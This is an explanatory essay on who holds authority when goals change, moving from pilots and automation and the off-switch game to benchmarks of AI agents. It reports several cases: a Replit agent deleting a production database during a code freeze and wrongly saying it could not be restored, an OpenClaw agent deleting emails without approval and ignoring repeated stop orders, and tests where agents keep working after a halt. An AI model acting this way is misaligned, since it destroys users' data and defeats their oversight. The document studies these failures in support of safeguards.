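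Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher on human-machine systems, argued that neither the human operator nor the automation should always have authority. Around 2000, he analysed what should happen when an engine-failure warning comes on during a take-off run. The crew can still stop on the remaining runway if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but should continue the take-off if it is above that speed. A valid warning before V1 therefore changes the goal from flying to stopping, often with a second or two left to act.

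Inagaki modeled the probabilities that the warning is false, that the pilot misjudges it, and that the pilot responds too late. He concluded that the decision to abort the takeoff should belong to the pilot at speeds well below V1 and to the automation at speeds very close to V1. If the pilot is likely to hesitate, the automation should take over earlier.

A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose automation stops the aircraft whenever the warning sounds. The warning is false one time in ten, and a needless stop costs 20, so the average cost is 2. A pilot can recognise some false warnings, which reduces the average cost of a timely decision to 0.5. But a late attempt to stop may run off the runway, at a cost of 100. If *r* is the probability that the pilot responds in time, the expected cost of leaving the decision to the pilot is

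*0.5r + 100(1 − r)*

With several seconds left, *r* might be 0.99, which gives the pilot an expected cost of about 1.5, lower than the automation's 2. With one second left, *r* might be 0.6, and the pilot's expected cost rises to 40.3. The pilot's and the automation's costs are equal when *r* is about 0.985, so even a very reliable pilot should lose authority when time is short enough.

The result depends on those costs, and a needless stop at high speed can itself cause an accident. If a needless stop cost 400 instead of 20, the automation's average cost would rise to 40 and the cost of a timely decision by the pilot to 10. The pilot should then keep the decision until *r* fell to about 0.67. Designers would need reliable figures for false warnings and response times, both of which vary with the aircraft, the pilot and the day.

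Shifting authority between the pilot and the automation also creates a new source of conflict, because crews can misread who has authority just as they can misread an automation mode. A pilot who thinks the decision is still theirs may push the thrust levers forward just as the automation closes them. Under the rule Pritchett cites, the captain would also remain responsible for a stop that the automation had commanded.

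### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used game theory to ask when a machine should let a person stop it. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to a human, but the robot is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth *E[U]*, the average of the possible values.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer to the human, who knows *U*, allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off.

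Deferring gives the human *U* when it is positive and 0 when it is not, so on average it is worth *E[max(U, 0)]*. For every possible *U*, *max(U, 0)* is at least as large as both *U* and 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the value of acting or of switching off:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch working. Deferring also helps when priorities change, because the human can answer according to their current goal and the robot does not have to infer it.

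Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without a human to ask, the robot should switch itself off. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

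*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e*

This beats switching off only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. A robot that is more confident in its action should tolerate less human error, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an error-free human | Deferring is best while human error is below |
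|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last row, a human who errs one time in twenty makes the outcome worse on average. This supports automatic overrides only if the robot's confidence is justified. A robot that relied on a single faulty sensor, as MCAS did, could be just as confident and still be wrong.

Several of the game's assumptions fail in a cockpit, most importantly that the robot loses nothing by waiting for an answer. Suppose the human errs 10 percent of the time, so a timely answer is worth 4.6, but a late answer leads to a loss of 30. If *r* is the probability of a timely answer, deferring is worth 4.6*r* − 30(1 − *r*), which beats switching off only if *r* is above about 0.87. *r* is unlikely to be that high in a conflict as short as the one at Paris.

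Switching off can also be harmful in flight, because an aircraft whose autopilot disconnects at 100 feet still has to land or climb, whereas a factory robot can stop and do nothing. If the pilot is unready, switching off might be worth −50, which makes it riskier to defer to someone who may press the switch. The pilot may also not know which action is better, and startled pilots probably do not err at a fixed rate. The game therefore most strongly supports the operator's authority in slower decisions, such as whether a drone should leave its survey, because the drone can circle safely while it waits.

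### European guidance on human-AI teams

EASA has started to build such distinctions into its guidance on machine learning. A concept paper it issued in 2024 sorts applications into three levels: assistance to a person, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. It divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system carries out tasks allocated in advance, to help the user reach their own goal. In collaboration, the human and the system work on a shared goal, maintain a shared awareness of the situation, and can change their strategy and reallocate tasks as they go.

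In the paper, the user has full authority in cooperation but may have only partial authority in collaboration, where the system makes and carries out some decisions under human supervision. This is closer to Inagaki's position than to a rule that the operator always decides. In November 2025, EASA released for public comment its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover assistance and teaming.

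A level describes a whole application, so designers still have to decide who prevails in each kind of conflict within it. A collaborative landing assistant could let the crew choose between landing and going around, but pull up by itself if the aircraft were about to fly into a hillside. For the crew to supervise that arrangement, the assistant would have to announce when it was taking control, when it had given control back, and when it could no longer protect them.

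## Do AI agents that follow written instructions keep up when the goal changes?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI agents often failed to change course when the goal changed, including some that did well when the task stayed the same. These agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model, carry out the actions it requests, such as running a command or deleting an email, and feed the results back to it. The operator, called the user in this field, states the goal in writing. Agents usually have no equivalent of a go-around switch, which replaces an autopilot's landing modes with new ones. When the goal changes, the program typically adds the new instruction below the old one, and the agent changes course only if the model's next outputs follow the newer text.

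### Where the old goal can survive

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent's internal state as the user's messages, the model's responses and the results of its actions. The model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When the state gets too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter version in a step called compaction. Anything the shorter version leaves out no longer reaches the model.

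Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a company's inactive customer records. The agent writes a plan, hands half the list to a second agent and starts a script that deletes the rest. Then the user learns that auditors need the records from 2024, and writes "keep everything from 2024". The old goal can survive in several places:

- The running script: if the agent reads messages only between steps, it can't react until the script ends. A script that deletes two records a second for 90 seconds will delete 160 more after a message that arrives at the 10-second mark.
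- The plan: the model may acknowledge the message and then carry on with the steps it wrote earlier.
- The summary: a later compaction may keep "delete inactive customers" and drop the exception.
- The second agent: it has its own context, which contains only the old instruction. In Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork the first agent would have to tell it, but an ordinary agent does so only if its model or its program sends the message.
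- The database: the script may already have deleted some 2024 records, so the agent now has to restore them as well as stop.

The summary is especially likely to drop instructions like this one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. The risk grows over long tasks because the context is compacted repeatedly. If each compaction had a 5 percent chance of losing an instruction, the instruction would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten of them.

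### Customers who move on to something else

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested three models on 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. A simulated customer worked through a list of goals, for example reviewing transactions and then disputing one. The researchers counted a change of goal as "recovered" if the agent acknowledged the new goal and did not transfer the customer to a human. They scored the work separately, giving partial credit for correct actions, following the rules and communicating well. On the newly written airline and retail tasks, the results were:

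| Model | Airline: changes recovered | Airline: task score | Retail: changes recovered | Retail: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 51.3% |

Acknowledging a new goal did not reliably predict achieving it. In retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from far more changes than Gemini did, but their task scores were almost the same. In those tasks, 89 percent of GPT-4o's calls to the shop's software counted as redundant, mostly because it repeated earlier lookups. Gemini's recovery rate was low partly because it kept following the previous plan for several turns.

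These simulated customers often announced the change outright. A real customer who only hints at one would be harder to follow.

### Interrupted web tasks

An agent that works on websites also leaves behind form entries and shopping basket items from the old goal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six models 165 tasks on sites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They first recorded how many actions the agent took on the original request, then replayed the run and interrupted it 60 percent of the way through with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

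When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing about 55 percent of tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 38 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1 30 percent and Mistral Large 3 23 percent. Most successes came within the first ten actions, and agents that had not adapted by then rarely did so later.

One of the map tasks shows how a model can take in a message without changing its work. The user asked whether walking or driving to a university would take longer, and by how much. After the agent had filled in a starting point, the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and compared times for the wrong journey. Similarly, the crew at Bristol changed the mode but left the old altitude selected. In the successful run, the agent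 edited the form and had the site recalculate the route.

The interruptions barely changed how many actions the models took. The average change ranged from one fewer action to 0.8 more, compared with runs without the new message. The amount of extra text varied more. Opus wrote 138 extra tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one), about 8 percent more, while Haiku wrote 1,699 extra, about 44 percent more. Much of Haiku's increase came from tasks it failed both with and without the message, so a user can pay for a long attempt to adapt that still fails.

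In the comparison runs, the agents never received the new message, but the researchers still judged them against the final goal. When the message would have added a requirement, Opus succeeded in only 13 percent of those runs. The gap between runs with and without the message shows that agents often acted on the messages, but not how much harm it does to learn the full goal late. Measuring that harm requires giving some agents the complete request at the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) makes this comparison for software. The user gives all the requirements at once, adds them gradually, or adds them gradually and also reports problems, and the finished program has to pass the same checks each time.

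### Updates in the middle of reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may want to correct the question before they finish. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted the reasoning at set points and inserted an update, such as a changed number in a maths problem. They worked mainly with openly available models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because the interfaces to commercial models don't allow this kind of interruption.

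Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late. The most common failure was "self-doubt", the researchers' term for cases in which the model generates doubts about whether the update is right, then continues with the original problem. It accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors after updates that arrived 30 percent of the way through. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, included an instruction to expect updates.

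To fix this, the researchers added a sentence after the update, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two sets of easier maths questions and reduced it on harder maths and programming. But a model should not trust all text presented as coming from its user, since an agent reads many web pages and emails written by other people. Adding the sentence is safe only if the program has checked where the message came from.

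With this help, continuing after an update usually took less text than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS used at most 10 percent more reasoning than it did without an update, even when the update came late.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, which the researchers call "panic". Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 percent. Like "self-doubt", the word describes a pattern in the output and is not evidence of a feeling. The result suggests that adding "quickly" to a new instruction when priorities change can make a model's answers less accurate.

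### The strongest coding agents

All these models were old by late 2026. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 coding agents, including several of that autumn's strongest. They let each agent work on a programming task up to a certain point, saved everything, and continued from there twice, once with no change and once with a change relevant to the task. Comparing the two continuations shows whether an agent failed because of the change or could not have done the task anyway.

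All 17 agents did worse when the goal changed. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.4 to 24.8 percent, Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.0 to 18.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5's from 53.8 to 16.1 percent. Of the cases where Astra succeeded without a change, it succeeded in only 30 percent when the goal changed.

A revised goal is only one of the twelve equally weighted kinds of change behind these figures. Others include edits by a colleague, a tool that starts to work differently, and evidence that has gone out of date. The standard for passing is also stricter after a change, because the agent may have to check the current state of things as well as produce working code, so part of the fall comes from skipped checks. The kind of change closest to a new instruction may be a requirement that becomes visible only partway through. On that kind, 13 of the 17 agents never succeeded in both continuations,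 and the best, Fable 5.1, scored 16.2 percent.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol received a cancellation after the action had already taken effect outside the workspace. The agent successfully compensated for the effect, according to the records, but it still failed because it had not preserved other work. In another case, the same model removed a function that a colleague had just added. All 39 original tests passed, so a user relying on them would not have noticed the loss.

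Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the agents. They announced the change, let the agent look up the current state, and then removed the conversation from before the change. The last step added the most for four of the five agents. All three together raised scores by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 percent. Raising the token limit helped at first, but going from 4 million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points.

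Removing the earlier conversation helped, which suggests that the record of work on the old task can hold an agent back. But compaction also removes earlier conversation, and it can lose an instruction that still applies. An agent probably does best if its program discards the old discussion but keeps a separate, current list of instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes part of this, a tool that extracts the user's lasting constraints and stores them outside the summary.

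### Drifting from a goal that still applies

An agent can also stray from a goal that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and measured it in a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent was instructed to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it also received emails and news articles pushing it towards profit, none of which were instructions. Another version reversed the two goals.

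The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how far the share of money going to suitable companies fell below its level in a run without pressure. All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

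In this experiment the agent should keep its old goal, but after a priority shift it should drop that goal. The wording of a message may not show which response is right. "Concentrate on profit" should not change the agent's goal if it comes from an unhappy investor, but should if it comes from the person in charge. An agent that follows both messages will drift from its goal, while one that resists both will miss real changes. The phrase "one and only goal" might make an agent more likely to miss real changes, though Arike and colleagues did not test how their agents responded to a new instruction from the user.

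In one test of a planned goal change, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money wrongly in 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it kept a few holdings it should have sold. All the agents were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones. These errors resemble a failure to adopt a new goal, but they are easier to avoid because the instructions described the switch from the beginning.

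Drift was generally much lower when the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the record did not explain most of the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew as the nonsense accumulated. They concluded that models tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier responses, but called the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Their conclusion fits the later finding that coding agents did better without the old conversation.

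Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because the best model already did so well on it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models resisted pressure in a similar simulation, but often drifted too when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. This matters for delegation because an agent that takes over a job may also take over a record of work toward the wrong goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also lists accumulated context as a factor in drift, along with outside pressure and how well the goal matches the model's values.

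### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that this happened "during a code freeze and shutdown", when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but he later wrote that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

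These accounts do not establish why the agent acted during the freeze. The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context, the agent may have had it and not followed it, or it may have treated the database as not covered by the instruction. NDTV reports that Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened".

When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent generated that answer after the fact, so it may not describe what caused the earlier action. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin accused it of lying, but a false statement does not by itself show an intention to deceive.

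The company's remedies suggest a weakness that does not depend on the model's reasoning. If the company had not already separated the databases, the agent had access to live data, and the freeze relied at least partly on the agent following an instruction.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using an agent called OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she said so, and it began deleting emails anyway.

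Yue's screenshots, described by Willison (2026), show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, killed all the processes there.

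The extent of the damage is less certain. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists an agent that "reportedly tried" to delete them.

Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. This is plausible, since her instruction was a prohibition, the type that summaries drop most often, but it does not come from a published technical investigation. The agent replied "I violated it" only after Yue had told it what it had done, so the reply does not show whether the instruction was in its context when it acted.

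The loss of the instruction during compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, when Yue's goal had not changed, but not why it kept going for the next three minutes while she sent new instructions. Those messages may have waited unread while the agent worked through a loop, or reached the model without changing its behaviour. The published screenshots don't show which.

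*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) shows that agents can keep working after an order to halt, whether or not they acknowledge it. The experimenter gave agents a harmless task, checking a server's disk, memory and load, and sent the order after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the order in the 20 trials where it appeared at the end of a command's output, but acknowledged it in all 20 where it arrived as a message in the conversation. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials, and ran about two and a half more commands on average, nearly all of the remaining work.

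Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of trials in the same set-up, so the failure is not common to all models. The models tested were also older and the task was harmless, and a model might respond differently to an order to stop deleting things. The results still show that an agent can acknowledge a stop order without stopping.

### Comparing the safeguards

Four kinds of safeguard can help when the user's goal changes, and they do different jobs:

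| Safeguard | Works if the model ignores the user's message? | Reverses completed actions? | Gives the agent the new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message during the task | No | No | Yes, if the model follows it |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Yes | Only those the checkpoint covers | No |
| Confirmation enforced by software | Yes, for the actions it covers | No, but it can prevent them | No |
| Stop control outside the model | Yes | No | No |

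The agent can learn what the user now wants only from a message. The tests suggest that a message is more effective when it is marked as coming from the user, it is stored where compaction can't remove it, and the agent checks the current state of its work before continuing. Even with this kind of help, the coding agents failed most of the time after a change.

A checkpoint saves the state of the work so that the user can return to it. Restoring one recovered Lemkin's data, but it can also undo a change of goal. The Stack quotes a description of a rollback that covers database changes and the "AI conversation context". If a user restores a checkpoint from before a code freeze, the instruction to freeze may disappear from the conversation, and the user would then have to repeat it. Restoring this kind of checkpoint also cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

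Requiring confirmation works best when software outside the model enforces it. Yue's request for confirmation was only text in the agent's context. If the email program had held every deletion until she approved it, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after losing that text. But agents can ask too often. In Rana and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o's frequent requests for confirmation crowded out information the customer needed, and its communication score fell to 11 percent. Users who are asked constantly will probably start approving requests without reading them. This is a reason to reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, such as permanent deletion, and let the agent archive emails freely.

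The evidence is clearest for stop controls outside the model. Munirathinam added a program that ended the agent's loop whenever a halt order appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23 percent when the models were left to stop themselves. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the program does not depend on the model's cooperation. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants. But the user has to be able to reach the control, and Yue's was in another room.

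After the user stops the agent, someone still has to find out what it did, repair what can be repaired, and write the new instruction before restarting it. The database may be left with some records deleted and others not, and a second agent may still be working on its half of the customer list unless the stop control halts it too. The Nagoya crew had a similar problem after they disconnected the autopilots, because the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had set it for the old goal.
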